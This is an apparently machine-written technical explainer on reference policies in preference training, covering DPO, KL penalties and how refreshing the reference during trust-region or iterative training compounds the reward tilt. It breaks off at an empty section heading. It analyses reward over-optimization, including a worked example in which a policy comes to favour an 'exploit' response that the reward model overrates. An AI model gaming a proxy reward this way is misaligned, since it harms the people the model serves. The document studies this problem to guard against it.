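# Updating the reference policy during preference training: trust-region DPO, iterative rounds and the limits that remain

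## What a reference policy does in preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model towards responses that people, or an automated judge, have marked as better than others. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, then usually fine-tune it on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and only then train it on preferences. The model at the start of preference training is the starting checkpoint, written $\pi_0$. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model produces that response.

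Most methods also use a second model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The training loss penalises departures of the trained model's output probabilities from those of the reference. In the standard recipe, the reference is a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint.

### Preference data and the proxy reward

Preference training uses a set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. The better response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the other is $y_l$. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy even when the labelling goes well.

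To turn comparisons into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A response that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88%. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. Researchers then train a second network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the observed labels as likely as possible.

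Training optimises those scores, but they are a proxy reward and only approximate what people want. The mismatch can arise in the human comparisons, before a reward model is trained on them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers on 60,000 comparisons, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Labellers liked the results, possibly because copying is a quick sign of accuracy, and the researchers warned that the models might be exploiting that shortcut.

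Reward over-optimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they kept optimising summaries against one fixed reward model. The summaries improved, then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Past some point, further optimisation was favouring text that the reward model scored too highly.

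### The penalised objective

The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and $\beta$ is the price of departure. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on this objective in 2019, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the typical form, for the same reason: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

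The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average log-ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. It is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the trained model than under the reference. It is measured in nats and is zero only if the two models give every response the same probability. Because the average is over the trained model's outputs, a response that the model no longer produces adds nothing, while one that the reference almost never produced and the model now produces often adds a lot.

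Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score, gives a sense of scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for its divergence from the reference. The divergence is therefore about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

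In practice, the training code samples a response and subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from its reward instead of computing the whole average. Since a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the log-ratio is a sum of per-token differences in log-probability. The penalty therefore applies at every token, whereas the reward model usually scores only the complete response.

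### The solution in closed form

This objective has an exact answer if training can reach any distribution over responses. Fix one prompt and fold the reward into the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ be its sum, and divide by it to get

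$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the trained policy $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

The best policy is the reference with each probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a dull one with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a good one with reference probability 0.1 and reward 1. The best policy gives the good response a probability of 0.23 at $\beta=1$, 0.45 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.9996 at $\beta=0.1$. A response to which the reference gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

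The tilt of a policy $\pi\propto\pi_0\exp(c\,r)$ is the factor $c$, which measures how strongly the reward has reshaped the starting checkpoint $\pi_0$. One run of exact optimisation against $\pi_0$ produces a tilt of $1/\beta$.

### From the solution to a loss on pairs

Reinforcement learning on this objective is laborious. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must sit in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of two of them by reading the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

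$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a prediction of human preferences written purely in terms of the policy and the reference. Fitting the policy so that it predicts the labels as well as possible gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

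$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad g_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights under training and $g_\theta(y)$ is a response's log-ratio, the same quantity that the KL divergence averages. No separate reward model appears, and no sampling takes place during training.

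*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rearrangement of the loss that makes the reference's role easier to see. A model's margin on a pair is its log-probability for $y_w$ minus its log-probability for $y_l$. If $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's margin and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's, the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}))$. The reference therefore contributes one number per pair, calculated from two log-probabilities. If the reference is frozen, that number never changes, so a developer can compute it once before training. The loss rewards the policy for favouring the better response by more than the reference does, so it can be low even when the policy still gives the worse response a higher probability.

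The gradient weights each preference pair by $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}))$. On the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so their margins are equal and every pair has a weight of one half. As the policy's margin $\Delta_\theta$ grows beyond the reference's margin $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, the weight falls toward zero.

This fading is useful. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of winners and lowered that of losers without this weighting, the method produced Reddit summaries that ended in one word repeated over and over. Yuan and colleagues object that the fading can come too early, a problem they call premature satisfaction. With $\beta=1$, a reference margin of $-3$ and a policy margin of $-1$, the policy still gives the worse response the higher probability, yet the pair's strength has already dropped to about 0.12. This is one motive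 for changing the reference, since copying the current policy into it would make the two margins equal and restore the strength to one half.

### What β sets, and what it leaves open

In the penalised objective $\beta$ is a price. In DPO it is an exchange rate between preferences and log-probabilities. If raters would choose $y_w$ with probability $p$, the loss on that pair is lowest when

$$\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

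If three in four raters share a preference, the right-hand side is about $1.1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the margin should move by 2.2 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, their default elsewhere, it should move by 11 nats, and at $\beta=0.01$ by 110 nats.

Most datasets, however, have only one label for each pair. On its own, such a pair looks like a preference with $p=1$, for which the formula gives no finite margin, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Only conflicting labels on similar pairs, the shrinking gradient and the end of training limit how far the policy moves. In practice, DPO therefore keeps the policy less close to its reference than the derivation suggests.

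Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much the choice of $\beta$ matters. They ran DPO from two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored, then tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with its own.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
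| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

Reducing $\beta$, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, generally improved performance until it suddenly dropped. The best values were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that developers of comparable models had been using, and halving $\beta$ once more undid much of the gain. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ left more tokens with probabilities far from the reference's, and they suspect that these extreme shifts cause the drop. The evidence covers two small models, one dataset and an automated judge, so the particular numbers will not carry over to other settings, but the pattern of improvement followed by a sudden drop is more likely to.

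$\beta$ does not determine how far a model moves from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences from the starting model. For some experiments they therefore made $\beta$ adjustable, to make runs comparable rather than as a safety measure. They raised it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short.

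### Two jobs that a fixed reference does at once

A reference policy can keep each update stable. Gradients come from limited batches of noisy data, so a large step can badly damage a model that was working well. A penalty for moving away from the reference keeps the steps small.

A reference policy can keep the final model close to a trusted starting checkpoint. The reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, many of them sampled from that checkpoint or similar models, and its scores are less reliable outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues used a KL term partly to keep the policy near responses the reward model had seen, and partly to stop it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Staying near the starting checkpoint may also preserve qualities that the reward doesn't measure. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, labellers judged only the style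 of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

With a frozen reference, one penalty limits both how fast the policy changes and how far it moves from its starting point, so there is little reason to separate the two. Reinforcement learning had nonetheless separated them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most of the early work, has an implicit penalty on distance from a recent version of the policy, which limits how fast the policy changes. The KL penalty towards the initial policy is an additional term. Gao and colleagues set that term to zero in most of their experiments, and the divergence from the initial policy rose throughout training. PPO's own penalty slowed the rise but did not stop it. *REBEL* (2024) updates a policy step by step and, for summarization, subtracts a separate KL penalty towards the initial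 policy from the reward.

When the reference policy changes during training, the KL penalty still limits how far the model moves in each iteration, but it no longer measures how far the model has moved in total. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training in several iterations, with a KL term that measures distance from the previous iteration's policy instead of the initial policy. According to the paper, this change "effectively weakens the KL regularization".

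How much that matters depends on whether distance from the starting checkpoint predicts harm and whether new feedback can replace a fixed reference. Researchers disagree on both questions and hold four views.

The most permissive view is that developers should refresh the reference freely, either between rounds of training or within a single run, as in trust-region DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists trust-region DPO among the methods that update the reference as training proceeds. Others would move only the centre of each step, the recent policy that a single update must stay near. They would keep a penalty for diverging from the starting checkpoint, $\pi_0$, in the objective throughout, so that $\pi_0$ still determines where training ends. On a stricter view, developers should trust one fixed base distribution and nothing derived from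 it by optimisation. The model case is the quantilizer, an agent that samples from the top fraction of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best option it can find. The last view lets the reference move but caps its total divergence from $\pi_0$, however many steps or rounds training takes.

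## Why repeated trust-region steps add up to almost unregularized optimization

Proponents of the four views disagree about what to do with a moving reference, but they all accept the same algebra. If a developer trains a model to the exact optimum of the penalised objective, makes the result the new reference, and repeats, the effect of the reward accumulates over the rounds. The penalty does not grow to match, because each round counts only the distance from the last reference. After enough rounds, the model ends close to where it would have gone with no penalty.

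### The tilts add

The exact solution against any reference is that reference with every probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Write $\pi_k$ for the policy after $k$ rounds. The first two rounds give

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

The scaling constant of the first round depends only on the prompt, so the second rescaling absorbs it. The same thing happens in every later round, and after $K$ rounds

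$$\pi_K(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z_K(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

After $K$ exact rounds with penalty $\beta$, the total tilt is $K/\beta$. A single exact round against the starting checkpoint with penalty $\beta/K$ produces the same policy, so ten rounds at $\beta=1$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta=0.1$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same recursion for image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*.

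The closed form has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. Refreshing the reference turns the posterior into the next prior. If the reward has not changed, the next round applies the same evidence again, so ten rounds count every preference ten times. In DPO at $\beta=0.1$, if three in four raters agree on a pair, each refresh adds another 11 nats to its optimal margin, even with no new information about the pair.

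If the penalty and the reward vary between rounds, the exponent is a sum:

$$\pi_K\propto\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_k}{\beta_k}\right).$$

When the reward stays the same and only the penalty varies, the whole sequence is equivalent to one round at an effective penalty of

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k 1/\beta_k}.$$

The effective $\beta$ is smaller than the smallest $\beta$ in the sequence. Three rounds with $\beta$ set to 1, 1 and 0.1 have an effective $\beta$ of 0.083. The tilt stays finite only if $\beta_k$ grows fast enough for the sum of $1/\beta_k$ to converge. Doubling $\beta$ every round, starting from 1, keeps the tilt below 2 however long training continues. If $\beta$ rises by only 1 each round, the tilt grows more slowly but still without limit.

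Ten exact rounds at DPO's usual $\beta=0.1$ give an effective $\beta$ of 0.01, and twenty give 0.005. Both values were too small for the Tulu model in Liu and colleagues' tests, though the comparison is rough because a DPO run on a fixed dataset doesn't reach the exact optimum.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A dull one has starting probability 0.9 and reward 0. A good one has starting probability 0.099 and reward 1. The third is an exploit: the reward model gives it 2, and people would dislike it, but the starting checkpoint produces it only once in a thousand samples. With $\beta=1$, exact rounds give these probabilities and divergences (in nats):

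| Round | Dull | Good | Exploit | KL of this step | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.139 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.180 | 1.356 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 0.187 | 2.668 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 | 0.163 | 4.180 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.053 | 6.232 |
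| 10 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 6.858 |

In the early rounds, probability moves from the dull response to the good one, and the exploit stays rare. If people would really rate the exploit at $-1$, average true quality rises from 0.10 to 0.48 by round three, then drops to 0.26 at round four and to about $-0.99$ by round ten. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.10 to almost 2. This reward over-optimization happens even though every round applies a full-strength KL penalty.

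Each round multiplies the odds of the exploit against the good response by $e$, so the exploit becomes more likely than the good response after $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, rounds. An exploit that started a thousand times rarer would need only about 11.5 rounds.

As $K$ grows, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward. The KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ approaches $\log(1/\pi_0(S))$, where $S$ is the set of those responses. In the example, this limit is $\ln 1000$, or 6.91 nats, and the divergence is close to it by round ten. The limiting policy maximises reward with no penalty. Some developers of reasoning models openly aim for this by dropping the KL term.

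The starting checkpoint $\pi_0$ keeps a little influence. If several responses tie for the highest reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were under $\pi_0$. A response with zero starting probability would also stay at zero, but this excludes nothing in a language model, because the output layer gives every token some positive probability. The remaining influence of $\pi_0$ is mostly on how long the policy takes to change.

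### Why small steps do not bound the total

In the example, no single step has a divergence above 0.19 nats, and the ten step divergences sum to 0.94 nats, but the final policy's divergence from the starting policy is 6.86 nats. A developer who logged only the step divergences would see them shrink to 0.003 nats by round ten and could mistake this for convergence to a safe policy.

KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It does not obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route with stops. To see where the missing nats come from, break the total into steps:

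$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_K\|\pi_0)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_K}\left[\log\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{k-1}(y)}\right].$$

Each term contains the log-ratio of one step, but averages it over the outputs of the final policy. The KL of that step averages the same log-ratio over the outputs of $\pi_k$, the policy at the time. For exact rounds the log-ratio is $r/\beta$ minus a constant, so the two averages differ only through the mean reward. If $R_k$ is the mean reward after round $k$, then

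$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_K\|\pi_0)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k-1})+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_K-R_k).$$

Mean reward never falls from one exact round to the next, so the last sum is never negative. In the example, that sum contributes 5.92 of the 6.86 nats.

The policy makes its largest changes while the exploit is still rare, so they barely affect each round's average log-ratio. The first round multiplies the exploit's probability by 6.3, a log-ratio of 1.84, but the exploit makes up only 0.6% of outputs at that point, so the round's average is just 0.079 nats. By round ten, nearly every output is the exploit, and the log-ratio from that same first round averages 1.83 nats over those outputs.

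Taking smaller steps over proportionally more rounds doesn't keep the final policy closer to the original. The KL of a step plus the KL of the same step measured backwards is exactly $(R_k-R_{k-1})/\beta$, so the step divergences sum to at most $(R_K-R_0)/\beta$, however many rounds training takes. In the example, this sum can never pass 1.9 nats at $\beta=1$. If the developer takes 100 rounds at $\beta=10$ instead of ten at $\beta=1$, training ends at exactly the same policy, but the steps sum to only about 0.095 nats and none exceeds 0.002. Spreading the same tilt over even more rounds can make the sum arbitrarily small without changing where training ends.

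Limiting the density ratio in each round also limits the total ratio, but the total limit is the product of the per-round limits, which grows quickly. If no round makes any response more than ten times as likely, ten rounds can still make one ten billion times as likely. Guarantees for quantilizers compound in the same way.

### Trust-region methods as mirror descent

This result predates preference training. Schulman and colleagues introduced trust-region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015 to keep reinforcement learning stable. Each update maximises an estimate of improvement, subject to a limit on the KL divergence between consecutive policies. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one that the estimate should still be accurate.

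Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, showed that TRPO is an approximate form of mirror descent, a general method for optimising over sets such as probability distributions. At each iteration, mirror descent replaces the objective by its linear approximation at the current point, then maximises that approximation minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. When the penalty is a KL divergence with weight $1/\eta$, the update has a closed form:

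$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,A_k(s,a)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $A_k$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the average action of policy $\pi_k$ in that situation. In preference training, the action is a whole response and the expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the linear approximation is exact. The advantage is the reward minus a constant for each prompt. With $\eta=1/\beta$, the update is the same as the refreshed-reference round derived above.

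The step penalty therefore affects how fast the policy changes but not which policy it converges to. Neu and colleagues proved that the exact version of TRPO converges to the policy with the highest unpenalised reward. Schulman and colleagues had claimed only that each policy improves on the last, which would still allow training to stall at a worse policy.

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, derived the same update from probabilistic inference. Their algorithm (MPO) alternates two steps. The first samples actions from the current policy and reweights them by $\exp(Q/\eta)$, where $Q$ estimates an action's total future reward. The second fits a neural network to the reweighted samples by supervised learning, under a further KL limit. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe the first step as regularizing towards the current policy. That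 policy changes with every iteration, so MPO also multiplies exponentials together across iterations.

In practice both algorithms cap the KL of each step instead of charging a price for it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues preferred a cap because reward and KL come on unrelated scales, which makes the price hard to choose. Neu and colleagues point out that this changes only the learning rate: a cap amounts to a new $\beta_k$ at every step. (TRPO's own limit measures the KL in the opposite direction from MPO's, but for small steps the two nearly agree.)

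Updates with a hard KL limit can reach the maximiser sooner than updates with a KL penalty. In the three-response example, if each update goes as far as it can within 0.19 nats, measured in MPO's direction, the exploit holds all of the probability after seven steps. Once its probability passes 0.83, moving the rest onto it takes less than 0.19 nats, so the limit no longer constrains the update.

*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) proves that keeping a fixed regularizer in the objective moves the optimum. For a single decision, the regularized optimum earns at most $U-L$ less reward than the true optimum, where $U$ and $L$ are the largest and smallest values of the regularizer. To recover the original optimum while still taking regularized steps, the paper penalises divergence from the previous policy instead.

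Their bound gives a rate for refreshed references. After $K$ rounds, the policy is the optimum for a fixed penalty of $\beta/K$ towards $\pi_0$. Its mean reward therefore falls short of the maximum by at most

$$\frac{\beta}{K}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

In the example, the bound on the shortfall is 6.9 after one round and 0.69 after ten. The actual shortfalls are 1.76 and 0.004, so the bound is loose, but it goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, for any reward and any starting checkpoint that gives the best responses some probability.

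Geist and colleagues, and Neu and colleagues, wanted repeated steps to approach unregularized optimization. Neu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent could collect rewards of 5, 50 or 200, with the largest farthest from its starting points. They compared several mirror-descent methods with one that kept a fixed uniform reference and a fixed penalty. At intermediate penalties, the methods with moving references sometimes found the path to 200. The fixed-reference method never found it at any setting, and Neu and colleagues called its combination of fixed reference and fixed penalty "a bad choice". They also tested methods that had no moving reference but made the penalty inversely proportional to the number of iterations. These performed slightly better than the mirror-descent methods, as one might expect, since ten rounds at $\beta$ equal one round at $\beta/10$.

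That conclusion depends on the setting. On the grid, the rewards were the real objective and the uniform reference held no knowledge worth keeping. In preference training, the reward is a proxy and the starting checkpoint holds most of what the model knows, so the same convergence guarantee is a reason for caution.

### How fast the updates converge

*Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) proves convergence both when the objective contains only the reward and when it also contains a fixed regularizer, with a faster rate in the second case. The regularizer is usually a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's actions are. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves linear convergence for the regularized problem, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor every iteration.

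Those results assume finite sets of situations and actions or similarly simple conditions. Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) extend the theory to very general spaces in *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces*. They report that earlier work had shown sublinear convergence in these spaces when the advantages are known exactly, and linear convergence under a further concentrability assumption, which limits how much two policies may differ in how often they visit each situation and take each action. Their own guarantees cover advantages that the algorithm must learn as it runs.

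Natural-gradient methods belong to the same family. They rescale the gradient so that step length measures the change in the policy's output probabilities instead of its weights. When a policy stores a separate adjustable score for each action, a natural-gradient step is exactly the multiplicative update above. In *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a control problem, where a natural-gradient step with a small enough step size equals one KL-regularized improvement against a suitable reference centred on the current policy.

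Convergence is generally faster with a fixed regularizer, because it gives the objective a single, well-defined peak that the policy can approach from any starting point. However, the policy converges to a different solution than it would without the regularizer.

### Where the exact result stops holding

Real training does not solve each round exactly, because a neural network shares its weights across all prompts and can't reach every distribution, and because developers stop each round after a limited number of gradient steps. A round that stops early adds less than $1/\beta$ to the tilt. But a DPO round can also add more, because no finite margin minimizes the loss on a pair with a single label.

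If round $k$ has error $e_k$, it produces a policy proportional to $\pi_{k-1}\exp((r+e_k)/\beta)$. After $K$ rounds the exponent is $(Kr+\sum_k e_k)/\beta$. Errors that vary randomly from round to round partly cancel, so their sum grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, while the reward term grows as $K$. Errors that repeat every round also grow as $K$. A reward model that overrates the exploit does so every round, so more rounds shrink the random error relative to the reward but not this bias.

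The cancellation also depends on how the algorithm limits its steps. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) compares mirror descent with TRPO on a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options with noisy rewards. One option was better by 0.5 or by 1, and the noise had variance 1. Mirror descent converged to the better option in every setting, since the noise averaged out over iterations. TRPO found the better option quickly but kept switching away from it, even when the gap was 1, and the paper proves that its total expected loss grows in proportion to time. This happens because each update uses its whole KL allowance, so it moves the policy just as far on a tiny, mistaken estimate as on a large, correct one. Capping the KL differs from penalizing it only in the learning rate, as Neu and colleagues observed, but with a cap that learning rate depends on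 the noise.

Soft updates slow the accumulation of tilt. Suppose that after each exact round the developer moves the reference's log-probabilities only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the new policy's. The reference then gains a tilt of $\alpha/\beta$ per round instead of $1/\beta$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the reference in the example needs a hundred rounds to reach the tilt that hard updates reach in ten. This is an approximation, because real soft updates blend weights rather than log-probabilities, but Zhu and colleagues also conclude that blending slows the accumulation in image generators without stopping it.

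The formula reweights every possible response, but a training run sees only the ones it draws, so it can miss an exploit or the best response. In the example, 100 samples from the starting checkpoint have about a 10% chance of containing the exploit, and a run that never draws it may never learn that the reward model scores it highly. Once a run does draw it and new rounds sample from the updated policy, the chance of finding it in 100 samples rises quickly, to about 47% after one exact round and about 96% after two. Neu and colleagues' grid world shows how a run can miss the best outcome. Very weak penalties led every method to settle early on the reward of 50, before it had found the path to 200.

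The last assumption is that the reward stays constant. If each round brings a new reward model or new labels, the exponent is the sum of the $r_k/\beta_k$, and a mistake in one round no longer repeats automatically. But the sum retains the earlier mistakes. Suppose that the exploit gets a reward of 0 from the sixth round on, while the good response keeps its reward of 1. The exploit's probability falls from 0.59 to 0.35 after one corrected round and to 0.17 after two. Correction proceeds at the same pace at which the error accumulated.

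In tasks with several steps, the exponent changes even if the reward does not, because the value of a turn depends on what the model will do in later turns, and that changes as the policy changes. Bhole and colleagues note that repeated updates in such tasks reweight the initial policy by the summed action values of all the earlier policies. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trains models that solve mathematics problems by running code over several turns, and its objective adds up the KL penalty turn by turn.

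### Exploration dies out

Bhole and colleagues also show how refreshing the reference affects a policy's randomness. They study the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in which a controller keeps a system near a target by setting each input to a fixed multiple of the measured state. Their controller must learn the system's dynamics from its own data. If every input were just a fixed multiple of the state, several different systems would produce the same data, so the controller adds random perturbations to its inputs, a practice engineers call probing.

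In their formulation, the probing is the randomness of a Gaussian policy with a KL penalty towards a Gaussian reference. If each policy becomes the next reference and the penalty weight stays constant, every improvement adds to the policy's precision (inverse variance). They prove that, for a system with known dynamics, the variance decays like $1/g$ with the number of iterations $g$.

One remedy is to temper the reference by raising the current policy's density to a power $\alpha$ below 1 and rescaling it, which widens the distribution before the next round. In one dimension the recursion is $H_{g+1}=\alpha H_g+S$, where $H$ is proportional to the precision and $S$ measures how strongly the objective penalizes a perturbation. Suppose $S=1$, $H$ starts at 1, and the weight is chosen so that the variance is $1/H$. Without tempering, the variance is $1/2$ after one iteration and $1/101$ after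 a hundred. With $\alpha=0.9$, it settles at $1/10$. Tempering also improves the guarantee for the controller itself, whose bound then shrinks geometrically in $g$ instead of as a power of $g$.

The proof that the variance decays assumes known dynamics. When the controller has to estimate the dynamics, Bhole and colleagues prove that tempering keeps the variance above a floor, but they leave open whether that floor is high enough to keep the data informative. All their simulations use $\alpha=0.9$, so they did not measure how much an untempered controller would lose.

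The three-response example behaves similarly, with a delay. The policy's entropy starts at 0.33 nats, rises to 0.92 at round three as probability spreads to the good response, and falls to 0.03 by round ten. By then, a batch of 100 samples for that prompt contains a response other than the exploit less than half the time, so a labeller would usually have no alternative to compare with the exploit.

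Tempering would not fix this model. It is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the current policy plus an entropy bonus. The bonus favours a uniform distribution over responses, which describes sensible text poorly. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, the tilt in the example never exceeds 10, but the exponent on $\pi_0$ shrinks by a tenth every round. The starting checkpoint eventually drops out of the formula, and the exploit's probability approaches 0.99995.

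## The case for refreshing the reference within one training run

If the reward stays the same and each update is exact, refreshing the reference only weakens the penalty, because the tilts from successive updates accumulate. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) nevertheless proposed refreshing as a remedy for over-optimization. They report that their method, trust-region DPO, lets a model move further from its starting checkpoint without losing quality.

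They refresh the reference in one of two ways. A soft update blends some of the trained model's weights into the reference after every optimization step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

A hard update copies the trained model into the reference every $\tau$ steps and keeps the reference fixed in between. At $\alpha=0$ the soft version is ordinary DPO. Because the reference changes during the run, a developer can't compute its log-probabilities in advance and has to keep the reference model in memory. Soft updates add only 4.0% to DPO's training time, and hard updates add 2.9%.

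The same change works for any loss that compares the trained model with a reference, and Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried it on two losses related to DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, so that every pair has a finite target margin. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses single responses labelled desirable or undesirable and weights gains and losses differently. The refreshed versions are called TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO.

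Despite their name, trust-region DPO methods limit the size of a step only through the learning rate and do not cap its KL divergence. The loss in *Trust Region Preference Approximation* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy with a reference, as DPO does, but also penalizes divergence from the policy of the previous step.

### The curvature argument

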